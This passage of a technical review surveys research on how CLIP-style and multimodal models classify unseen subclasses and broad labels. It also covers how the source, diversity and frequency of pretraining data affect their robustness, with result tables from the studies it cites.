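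Selecting difficult examples seems to have hurt accuracy on Living-17. When Zhang and Ré kept the contrastive loss but sampled images at random, worst-subclass accuracy with the ResNet-50 rose from 62.0% to 67.4%. The subclasses in this training set are about equally common, so random sampling already covers all of them.

Zhang and Ré also tried an even simpler method that did about as well, giving each test image the label of the most similar training image, without any training. This raised worst-subclass accuracy on Living-17 from 6.0% to 64.0%. In effect, every labelled photograph serves as a vector for its class, so a photograph of a gibbon only has to be closest to another photograph of a gibbon to get the right label.

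### Several names for one class

Text can supply extra vectors without any labelled images. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, proposed the following procedure:

1. List some subclass names for each superclass, for example "gibbon" and "gorilla" for "ape".
2. Run zero-shot classification over all the subclass names together, and separately over the superclass names.
3. Multiply each subclass's probability by that of its superclass, and output the superclass of the subclass with the highest product.

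They took the subclass names either from the dataset's own hierarchy or from GPT-3, a language model, which they asked for ten types of each class. On the BREEDS tasks, a version of CLIP's ViT-L/14 that takes larger images had these accuracies:

| Task | Superclass names (%) | GPT-3's subclass names (%) | True subclass names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Non-living-26 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 90.7 |
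| Entity-13 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 92.6 |
| Entity-30 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 88.9 |

Using the true subclass names adds almost 19 points of accuracy on Entity-30, while using GPT-3's adds 1.4. Better recognition probably explains only part of the larger gain. Entity-30 counts acorns as fruit and knee pads as footwear, and a classifier given the true list has this information. GPT-3 is unlikely to have listed either. Someone who knows what the label should cover could write a list that gives a gain closer to the larger one. The list doesn't have to be exact. Accuracy on Entity-30 was still 86.7% when Novack and colleagues added ImageNet subclasses that weren't in the dataset.

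The multiplication in the third step protects against poor lists. Averaged over the datasets, GPT-3's names gave 71.6% accuracy without the multiplication, below the 73.3% for plain superclass names, and 74.5% with it. With true names, the multiplication lowered accuracy slightly, from 86.4% to 85.1%.

Novack and colleagues also varied how broad the classes were by moving down the ImageNet hierarchy. At the top level, using the true subclass names raised accuracy from 67.4% to 97.1%. At the sixth level, where 96% of the classes had no subclasses, the gain was about 2 points.

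These are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether the worst subclasses improved. Moayeri and colleagues measured that for a more general method. They asked a language model for the kinds of each class, and also for its possible states ("sliced"), backgrounds, accompanying objects and other sources of variety. This gives a class c many vectors v_c,i. Its score for an image is the average of the k largest cosines, with k = 16:

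s_c(u) = (1/k) Σ v_c,i · u, summed over the k vectors closest to u

Averaging over all the vectors would reduce each class to one vector again, because the mean of the products v_c,i · u equals the mean vector times u. With averaging over only the closest 16, an unusual ape can score highly if it resembles a few of the descriptions.

Accuracy rose sharply on some subclasses, from 46% to 74% on king penguins and from 50% to 72% on pipe organs, a subclass of "keyboard instrument". Across the four BREEDS tasks, the changes with CLIP's ViT-B/16 were much smaller. Average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 79.5%, and accuracy on the worst fifth of the subclasses rose from 35.9% to 38.6%. CHiLS reached 79.4% and 38.4% in the same tests, so the extra descriptions added little to what subclass names already provide. On Living-17, accuracy on the worst tenth rose from 54.7% to 59.3%.

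A smaller k helps unusual images more, but it also lets a single misleading description put an image in the wrong class. Moayeri and colleagues found that lowering k kept improving accuracy on the worst classes even after overall accuracy had begun to fall. The lists can also be wrong. For Living-17, the language model listed the gibbon as both a kind of ape and a kind of monkey.

### Broad names and larger models

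Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, tested whether these models are generally weak at recognizing broad class names. They supplemented ImageNet's thousand classes with 820 broader ones from WordNet, such as "feline", which includes "leopard". They scored each image for a broad class in two ways, by its similarity to the broad name and by its highest similarity to any of the most specific names below it. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is high when the images that belong to a class rank above those that don't.

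| Model | Broad name (%) | Pooled specific names (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 24.9 | 58.7 | 33.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 33.6 | 72.3 | 38.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million pairs | 20.1 | 54.5 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 2 billion pairs | 25.0 | 62.7 | 37.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 2 billion pairs | 31.6 | 72.5 | 40.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, 2 billion pairs | 32.7 | 74.9 | 42.2 |

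OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. Pooling specific names gave better results than using the broad name for 775 of the 820 broad classes, and the difference in points grew with both model size and data. Xu and colleagues conclude that scale may make the problem worse. In relative terms, however, the gap narrowed between the first and last OpenCLIP rows, as the score for broad names rose from 37% to 44% of the pooled score. Larger models improved with broad names, but they gained more points with specific ones. As with CHiLS, the pooled score also benefits from a complete list of what each class contains, and some of the broad classes, such as "signal", are very abstract.

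The type of training text mattered more than scale. UniCL, a model trained on the class names of a larger version of ImageNet that includes many broad classes, scored 38.2% with broad names. This was higher than any CLIP model, and pooling added only 3 points. After its developers added captioned images to the training data, its score on ImageNet's specific classes rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, but the gain from pooling grew to 28 points. Xu and colleagues link this to how rarely captions use the broad words.

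A second test showed that how well a text matches an image's level of detail can affect CLIP's score more than whether the text is correct. CLIP's ViT-B/32 had to rank a correct but brief text, such as "a photo of a dog", above 100 incorrect ones. Mean average precision was 55.7% when the incorrect texts were captions of random other images, but 4.5% when they were captions with one object replaced by something not in the picture. "A photo of an ape" is also correct but brief, which may partly explain why it matches many images of apes poorly.

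### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in words. It could in principle recognise a gibbon and then use its general knowledge that gibbons are apes. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested this with about a million four-choice questions, which ask for the right label at each level of a hierarchy. The wrong options are the three labels at that level that best match the image according to SigLIP, a CLIP-style model. Their main measure is the share of images for which a model is right at every level:

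HCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[the answer for image i at level j is right]

The next table shows their results on ImageNet's animals. The last column gives the share of correctly identified animals for which the broader labels were also right, calculated by dividing the second figure by the first.

| Model | Most specific label right (%) | Every level right (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-L | 81.1 | 12.6 | 15 |
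| SigLIP | 86.9 | 24.4 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 56.0 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5 | 64.1 | 80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.5 | 56.4 | 72 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9 | 59.6 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 67.7 | 79 |

The multimodal language models are no better than the CLIP-style models at naming the animal, but they are far better at placing it in broader groups. The wrong answer options exaggerate this difference somewhat, because they are hardest for SigLIP and probably for similar models. GPT-4o still got at least one broader group wrong for about a fifth of the animals it had named correctly.

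This measure requires every answer about an image to be right, so it falls quickly as levels are added. If a model had 90% accuracy at each of six levels and its errors were independent, only 53% of images would pass. The measure does not compare accuracy between subclasses.

Tan and colleagues attribute the open models' errors to their language component. They replaced each image with its correct specific name and asked the same questions in text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then got every level of the hierarchy right for only 68.1% of ImageNet's animals, and for 52.1% of the animals in iNaturalist, whose hierarchy follows biological classification. Linear classifiers trained on the model's visual features, one for each level, did better than the model on birds and plants, though they had the advantage of learning the hierarchy from labels. Zhang and Ré similarly found that CLIP's features supported better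 answers than the model gave.

The explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o. It got every level right for 96.9% of the iNaturalist animals when given only their names, but for only 43.0% when given pictures, partly because it identified just 63.8% of them. On ImageNet's artefacts, it scored only 42.3% even when given the name. Since it could classify almost all the animals by name, it probably doesn't lack that much information about household objects, so WordNet's categories for artefacts may partly explain the low score.

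Simple remedies helped little. Putting a complete bird taxonomy into the prompt didn't solve the problem. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about plants raised how often it got every level right from 17.7% to 29.3% on plants, but only from 56.0% to 58.6% on ImageNet's animals.

Model size made more difference than model generation. On the iNaturalist animals, the score rose from 19.4% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 35.7% with the 72-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-VL, from 2025, scored about the same as Qwen2.5-VL at the smaller size. At 32 billion parameters, it scored higher on the animals (32.4% against 26.9%) and lower on the plants (19.2% against 24.6%). GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

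## Scale, source and diversity of the pretraining data

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes mainly from zero-shot tests in which the classes stay the same and the images change, for example from photographs to sketches. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its size, its use of captions, and the number and source of its training images, and any of these could explain the robustness. Knowing which one does could also help developers decide how to change the pretraining data to cover subclasses that a task's labels leave out.

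### CLIP's robustness in 2021

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. As the test sets became less like ImageNet, the ResNet's accuracy fell while CLIP stayed fairly accurate. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that most ImageNet-trained models lost about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lost 6.

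The advantage was much larger on sketches. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% on ImageNet would reach about 14% on sketches. CLIP's effective robustness, its margin over that baseline, was therefore about 28 points or more.

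This advantage comes with several caveats. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP models adapted to ImageNet were only about as robust as the best earlier ImageNet models. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, a 2024 pilot study, found that CLIP improved on standard models under natural shifts but generally not under the other kinds of shift it tested. Shi and colleagues showed that part of the margin comes from using ImageNet photographs as the reference. OpenAI also never released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check how many of its images resemble the test images. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book on models that combine images and text, raises this caveat about the original results.

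### Five candidate causes

Radford and colleagues found that the architecture and size of CLIP models did not affect their effective robustness. Fang and colleagues then examined five other possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive objective.

To isolate the effect of the captions, they needed images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. This text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained a CLIP model on the images with their text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their labels. On most shifts the two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to OpenAI's models. The CLIP model reached only 31.5%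 accuracy on ImageNet with the original text, compared with 50.5% when each caption was a template containing the class name. Starting from OpenAI's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images, are more robust than ImageNet models. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues removed nearly all the language from this training by pretraining a network on the images alone, then fine-tuning it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness.

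The prompts and the training objective explained little of the effective robustness. Among more than a hundred combinations of templates and class names, some raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would for the same loss of accuracy. Models pretrained contrastively on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. To assess the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues, in which training on a random subset changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

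That left the training distribution as the remaining explanation. Fang and colleagues describe CLIP's as "more diverse", but their main comparison is between ImageNet and YFCC, which differ in much besides diversity. The experiments are good evidence that the source of the images matters, but weak evidence about which property of the source is responsible. They also don't settle the role of captions, since Xue and colleagues found on two other datasets that replacing captions with labels made models less robust.

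### Mixing sources

If diversity is the cause, combining several sources should help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on six collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs, from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two general crawls of the web. No source was best on every shift: Shutterstock was best on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit on ObjectNet, while the models from all six sources lay on the same line on ImageNet-V2.

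A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a web crawl, had a line between those of models trained on either source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Training on all 30 million available pairs gave the same line as training on the 15 million, so doubling the data didn't offset the effect of mixing the sources.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each dataset has inputs yθ plus noise, where the direction θ separates the classes in that dataset. Suppose that a linear classifier trains on n examples in d dimensions from a dataset with direction θ. Test set i has its own direction θᵢ and signal-to-noise ratio sᵢ. When n and d are large, the classifier's accuracy on that test set satisfies:

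Φ⁻¹(accᵢ) = k · sᵢ · cos(θᵢ, θ)

The factor k contains everything about the quantity of data and the training algorithm, and grows with √(n/d). Dividing the equation for the shifted set by the one for the standard set removes k:

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = s₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (s₁ cos(θ₁, θ))

The right-hand side is the slope of the line. It depends on the direction of the training data but not on the amount. Adding data from the same source therefore moves a model along its line, while using a different source gives a different line.

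An example with invented angles shows why mixing sources dilutes robustness. Suppose photographs lie at 0° and sketches at 60°, with equal signal-to-noise ratios. A source at 0° gives a slope of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5, and a source at 30° gives cos 30° / cos 30° = 1. An equal mixture lies at 15° and gives cos 45° / cos 15° = 0.73. At 84% accuracy on photographs, models trained on the first source, the second source and the mixture would score 69%, 84% and 77% on sketches.

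Dilution is a disadvantage only if one knows which shift to expect. If no source is best on every shift, a mixture gives neither the best nor the worst result on each. The theory also suggests that filtering a large pool is a better way to use it. Keeping the examples that agree most with an already robust model moves the slope towards that model's. The makers of LAION did something like this when they discarded pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.3 for similarity, though Nguyen and colleagues don't think their theorem fully justifies that filter.

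### More images, finer labels or more subclasses

Ramanujan and colleagues asked a similar question about models fine-tuned after pretraining, and theirs is the only study here that directly varied subclasses. The task was again iWildCam, with 129,809 training photographs of 182 kinds of animal. The standard test uses photographs taken by the training cameras on other days, and the shifted test uses photographs from new cameras. The measure is macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. The researchers used labels to pretrain several types of network on altered versions of ImageNet and other datasets, fine-tuned them on the camera photographs, and compared the resulting lines.

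| Change to the pretraining data | Range tested | Effect on robustness to new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 5,000 to 1.28 million | More images helped; 5,000 gave no benefit |
| Fineness of the labels | 5 to 1,000 classes | Finer labels helped; even 5 classes gave some benefit |
| Type of class | 600 objects or 400 animals | None |
| More classes or more images per class | Fourfold trade-off, total fixed | None |
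| Subclasses per superclass | 4, 8 or 12, total fixed | None |
| Source | ImageNet, iNaturalist, generated images, fractals | Fractals helped less; the others were alike at 150,000 images |

Pretraining on just 25,000 images, a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, already made models clearly more robust than training from scratch. Finer labels had a smaller and uneven effect. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly, merging them further into 37 had no additional effect, and going down to 17 reduced it again.

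For the subclass experiment, Ramanujan and colleagues used the BREEDS hierarchy to group ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses of 12 each, and pretrained on the superclass labels. "Bird", for example, covered king penguins, quails and ten other classes. When they cut the number of subclasses per superclass to 4, they took three times as many images from each. The lines for 4, 8 and 12 subclasses were very similar. A parallel experiment with seven large groups from iNaturalist also produced very similar lines.

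This is evidence against a simple rule that pretraining on more kinds of thing makes a model more robust, but the experiment didn't test unseen subclasses. The test images came from new cameras and showed animals already covered by the task's labels. A model pretrained on quails and penguins may handle a new camera as well as one pretrained on twelve kinds of bird, but still perform differently on a thirteenth kind. Su and colleagues did hold out subclasses, and found that going from one to four subclasses in the labelled data reduced the extra miscalibration on unseen ones. The two studies also cover different ranges, since Ramanujan and colleagues never went below four.

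Ramanujan and colleagues' result on quantity seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who had ruled out quantity as a factor. The difference probably lies in the stage of training and the scale. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had reduced the task-specific data, while Ramanujan and colleagues reduced the pretraining data, down to a few thousand images. At larger scales, Ramanujan and colleagues found no effect of quantity either. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million pairs and fine-tuned on iWildCam lay on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. In zero-shot tests on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, going from 10 million to 100 million LAION pairs didn't noticeably change the line.

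The findings may not carry over to other tasks. Pretraining on ImageNet gave no clear gain in effective robustness on FMoW or for most pairs of styles in DomainNet. One exception in DomainNet was training on infographics and testing on sketches, where merging the pretraining labels into 232 classes removed almost all of the benefit. That shift was much more sensitive to how fine the pretraining labels were than iWildCam was.

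### Removing the images that resemble the test

A simpler explanation for CLIP's results is that its 400 million web training images include many sketches, so ImageNet-Sketch may not be much of a shift for it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The accuracy of a LAION-trained CLIP model on sketches also rose with their similarity to its training data, from 35% when the closest training image was quite different to as much as 69% when the training data contained a copy.

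They tested the explanation by removing images and retraining. With s(t, x) for the similarity of a test image t to a training image x, as measured by another CLIP model, they removed x from LAION if, for any test image t:

s(t, x) > max over ImageNet training images z of s(t, z)

After pruning, no sketch in the test set had a closer match in CLIP's training data than in ImageNet. This pruning goes well beyond removing near-duplicates, and took out 8.3 million of about 201 million images. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still some 30 points above the accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained model. Removing the images closest to all six test sets at once lowered it only slightly further, to 44.1%. By this test, close matches account for roughly 15% of CLIP's advantage over an ImageNet-trained model on sketches.

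A year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), much the same group removed a whole visual style from the training data and reached a very different result. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the unlabelled images. Setting the classifiers to 98% precision left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed natural images with renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets for CLIP models with the same architecture and number of training images.

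| Pretraining images (57 million) | Natural test images (%) | Rendition test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the pretraining data contained none, while accuracy on natural images didn't fall. The second row shows that this drop came from the missing renditions rather than from a side effect of the sorting. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which suggests that adding more photographs wouldn't remove it.

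The two experiments removed different things. For a test sketch of a dog, the first removed sketches that closely resembled it, which would mostly be other sketches of dogs. Sketches of cats, chairs and aeroplanes stayed in, and according to the later classifiers, at least 6.4% of the pruned collection still consisted of renditions. CLIP could therefore learn what sketches look like from sketches of other objects, and what dogs look like from photographs. The second experiment removed the style altogether. The measurements from the two experiments are compatible, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that the second directly challenges their earlier conclusion. CLIP seems to need examples of the style, but not of the same object in that style.

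### Known classes in partly known styles

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs of every class plus chosen combinations of class and style from DomainNet, keeping the total amount of data similar. They always tested the models on sketches of the same held-out classes.

| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the held-out sketches (%) |
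|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes in the test | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside the test | 27.1 |
| Other styles | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes in the test | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of the held-out classes themselves | 44.3 |

The "other styles" are clip art, paintings, infographics and quick line drawings, and they cover all the classes. They raised accuracy by more than 10 points even though none were sketches, so variety of style helps in this setting.

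The effect of adding sketches depended on which classes they showed. If the model had trained on sketches of cats but not dogs, and both were possible answers, the cat sketches did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of assigning every sketch to one of the classes it had trained on as sketches. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The best mixture without sketches of the held-out classes closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between photographs alone and full coverage.

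A similar shortcut could affect subclasses. If the only white animals in a set of labelled images are wolves, a classifier may learn to label white animals as wolves and then mislabel a polar bear. Kempf and colleagues varied style, not subclass, so this is only an analogy.

The models generalised poorly in one style, quick line drawings. A model scored 50.7% on classes it had seen in that style during training and 1.7% on the others. The training captions often named the style, which might have led the model to treat the drawings separately, but with captions that never named it, accuracy on the classes not seen as line drawings was still only 0.7%. Kempf and colleagues then compared which internal units mattered most for recognising each class. Line drawings shared fewer of these units with other styles than those styles shared with one another. If a network processes drawings separately,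 what it learns about dogs from photographs does little to help it recognise drawings of dogs.

These models were also more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures of styles. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the richer information in captions, whereas Fang and colleagues found that captions made no difference. Both used the Flickr captions for ImageNet photographs, but Fang and colleagues trained on those photographs alone. Captions may help mainly when the images vary enough for the text to connect different pictures of the same thing.

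### Covered, but poorly learned

A model can see an image much like the test image during pretraining without learning its class name. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) compared two predictors of accuracy after fine-tuning, using five benchmarks that test a model on a style or location absent from its fine-tuning data. The first was the test image's similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M. The second was alignment, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and its correct class name before fine-tuning. Alignment predicted accuracy much better.

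They then discarded the test images with the lowest alignment scores, where many labels were wrong, and those with the highest, where the label often appeared as text in the picture. They divided the remaining images at a score of 0.21. The table shows average accuracy for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | Well-aligned images (%) | Poorly aligned images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
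| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target style | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, the best single method in the comparison, keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original in weights and outputs. Its accuracy is about 6 points below that of training on the target style for well-aligned images and 19 points below for the others. The two-step method that worked well on Living-17 barely improves on ordinary fine-tuning here. Fine-tuning on other styles evidently adds little to what pretraining already provided.

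Poorly aligned images are also inherently harder to classify, which is why even training on the target style reaches only 75.8% on them. Many show the object small or in a crowded scene. Zero-shot classification uses a measure close to alignment, so alignment unsurprisingly predicts which images a fine-tuned version of the same model gets right. The 19-point shortfall is more informative because it shows that a better-trained model could have classified many of these images correctly.

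The benchmarks test new styles and places, but Teterwak and colleagues' alignment measure is also relevant to subclasses that a class name fits badly, such as gibbons under "ape". Many photographs of gibbons would probably score as poorly aligned, even if the pretraining data covered gibbons well.

CLIP can even be at a disadvantage when a task is far from its pretraining data. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) adapted CLIP to new tasks and then applied shifts of increasing strength. CLIP often reached near-perfect accuracy without a shift. But even a mild shift could lower its accuracy disproportionately compared with models trained from scratch, if pretraining had rarely included that kind of shift. Further training on the same kind of shift made CLIP considerably more robust in general.

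Li and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy at one strength of shift poorly predicts its accuracy at the next. They trained small networks on handwritten digits that were clean or had very slight noise. With ordinary training, the networks that did best at the fourth of ten noise levels scored 77.8% at that level, 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. A ResNet-50 scored higher, but its accuracy also fell across these levels, from 97.4% to 84.0% to 54.8%. Most of the benchmarks behind CLIP's reputation test each shift at a single strength, so they could miss a drop like this.

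### Newer collections, and what carries over to subclasses

Recent comparisons of larger collections also favour data selection over size. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) covers CLIP models pretrained on LAION, Google's WebLI, and the filtered collections DataComp and DFN. Larger models weren't reliably more robust to changes in factors such as viewpoint and scale, and a ViT-L/14 fell to 30.3% accuracy under changed viewpoints. Models trained on DataComp-1B relied less on the background. These tests varied how a picture presents an object rather than which subclass it shows.

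*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four ViT-L/14 models with different pretraining data, mostly on images meant to cause errors. Training on all of one web collection, without stricter selection, brought minimal benefits. On ImageNet-R, the four models' failure rates were all between 6.3% and 9.5%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the training data matter little for artistic styles. The rates may instead be similar because every large web collection already contains plenty of renditions, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest.

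Architecture may matter a little. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba, which processes its input as a sequence with a running memory. After training on the same 12 million image-text pairs, the best Mamba model averaged 35.2% accuracy on five ImageNet variants, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer. It was also 2.3 points more accurate on a broad set of ordinary classification tasks, so its gain on the ImageNet variants may reflect a general improvement rather than effective robustness.

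Almost all of this evidence concerns the style or source of the images. The closest evidence on subclasses is Shen and colleagues' experiment on Living-17, in which pretraining helped only if the data included the target subclasses. That resembles the result for renditions, where removing the whole category hurt performance. None of these studies repeated the first removal experiment, which tested sketches, on subclasses. That would mean removing the polar bear images most like the test images and keeping the rest.

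*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) is more relevant to subclasses, because "subcategory" is one of the visual factors on which it compares models. On each factor, CLIP models trained on LAION followed different trends from those trained on OpenAI's data, and neither source was always better. On subcategory, shape and pattern, fine-tuned CLIP models were slightly more robust than other models that had only used more pretraining data.

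## How often a subclass occurs in the pretraining data

A collection that includes polar bears may still include very few of them. If a fraction p of the web's captioned images show a subclass, a random sample of N images contains about Np images of that subclass. Increasing the sample from 400 million to 4 billion images multiplies the number of polar bears and the number of brown bears by ten, so the ratio between them stays the same.

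These ratios can be extreme. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Meta's researchers rebuilt the procedure behind CLIP's dataset and matched web captions against 500,000 search terms. They found that 3.2% of the terms accounted for 94.5% of the 5.6 billion matches. Switching to another web source rarely helps much, because the same things tend to be rare everywhere. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared concept frequencies in four datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97.

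### Accuracy and the logarithm of the count

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tasks, mostly class names and nouns from captions, appeared in five pretraining datasets. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained every word of the concept's name and RAM++, an image-tagging model, gave the concept a probability of at least 0.7. RAM++ was given a short description of each concept. Captions alone would have been unreliable, since the image and caption shared no concept in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

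They then compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models on 17 classification datasets. Average accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count n:

accuracy(n) ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n

The table shows average accuracy (%) for concepts in each range of counts. The last column gives an estimate of b, calculated as a third of the rise in accuracy from the 1–10 range to the 1,000–10,000 range.

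| Pretraining data and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 9.1 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 5.9 |

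Suppose that b is 6 and that a dataset has 100,000 examples of brown bears and 1,000 of polar bears. The expected gap is 6 × log₁₀(100,000/1,000) = 12 points. Increasing the polar bear examples to 10,000 would halve the gap, and increasing them to 100,000 would close it. In general, closing the gap requires as many examples of the rare subclass as of the common one.

Enlarging the whole dataset doesn't close the gap under this formula. If every count grows by a factor k, both accuracies rise by b · log₁₀ k, so the difference between them stays the same. A dataset of 40 billion pairs would raise the polar bear count to 100,000, but the brown bear count would rise to 10 million. The gap can narrow only if the relation between count and accuracy changes, for example because accuracy on brown bears is already near 100%.

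The table suggests that the relation does change, since the slope is shallower for LAION-400M than for the smaller datasets. A concept's own count also explains only part of its accuracy. For concepts with only 1 to 10 matched pairs, the same architecture reaches 52.1% accuracy after training on LAION-400M and 25.6% after training on CC-12M. The larger dataset presumably helps by including images of related things.

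The low counts are also unreliable. The larger LAION model did slightly better on concepts with no matches than on those with 1 to 10. Udandarao and colleagues set the tagger's threshold high to avoid false matches, which also made it miss real ones, so a count of zero doesn't mean the concept is absent.

Accuracy dipped for some concepts with more than 10,000 matches in the two smallest datasets. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that the dips come from ambiguous names, such as "watch" and "bear", and broad ones, such as "dog", which cover many different-looking subclasses.

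### Rare images and rare names

A subclass can be hard to find because its pictures are rare or because captions seldom use its name. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to count concepts under all their names. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms, searched LAION's captions for them, and used the language model Llama 2 to discard captions where the word referred to something else, such as "tiger shark" in a search for "tiger". The night snake was among the rarest ImageNet classes, and it was one of more than ten classes on which CLIP's accuracy was below 10%.

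Their simplest remedy replaces each class name with its most frequent synonym. For example, "cash machine" becomes "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION's captions. ImageNet's "ice bear" is probably another name that few captions use. A second remedy retrieves up to 500 pretraining images per class, trains a linear classifier on them, and combines it with the zero-shot classifier. The table gives average accuracy over nine datasets for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. Rare classes are the least frequent fifth of each dataset's classes.

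| Pretraining data | Method | Common classes (%) | Rare classes (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Original names | 65.7 | 52.5 | 13.2 |
| LAION-400M | Most frequent synonyms | 67.8 | 56.9 | 10.9 |
| LAION-400M | Synonyms and retrieved images | 72.5 | 56.0 | 16.5 |
| LAION-2B | Original names | 68.6 | 58.4 | 10.2 |
| LAION-2B | Most frequent synonyms | 69.8 | 61.8 | 8.0 |
| LAION-2B | Synonyms and retrieved images | 76.2 | 63.6 | 12.6 |

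Changing the names raised accuracy on rare classes by 3 to 4 points without changing the model, so some of the rare classes' disadvantage came from the words in the prompt. On ImageNet alone, the gain was 1 point or less. Retrieving images helped common classes more than rare ones, perhaps because the search found fewer good images of the rare ones.

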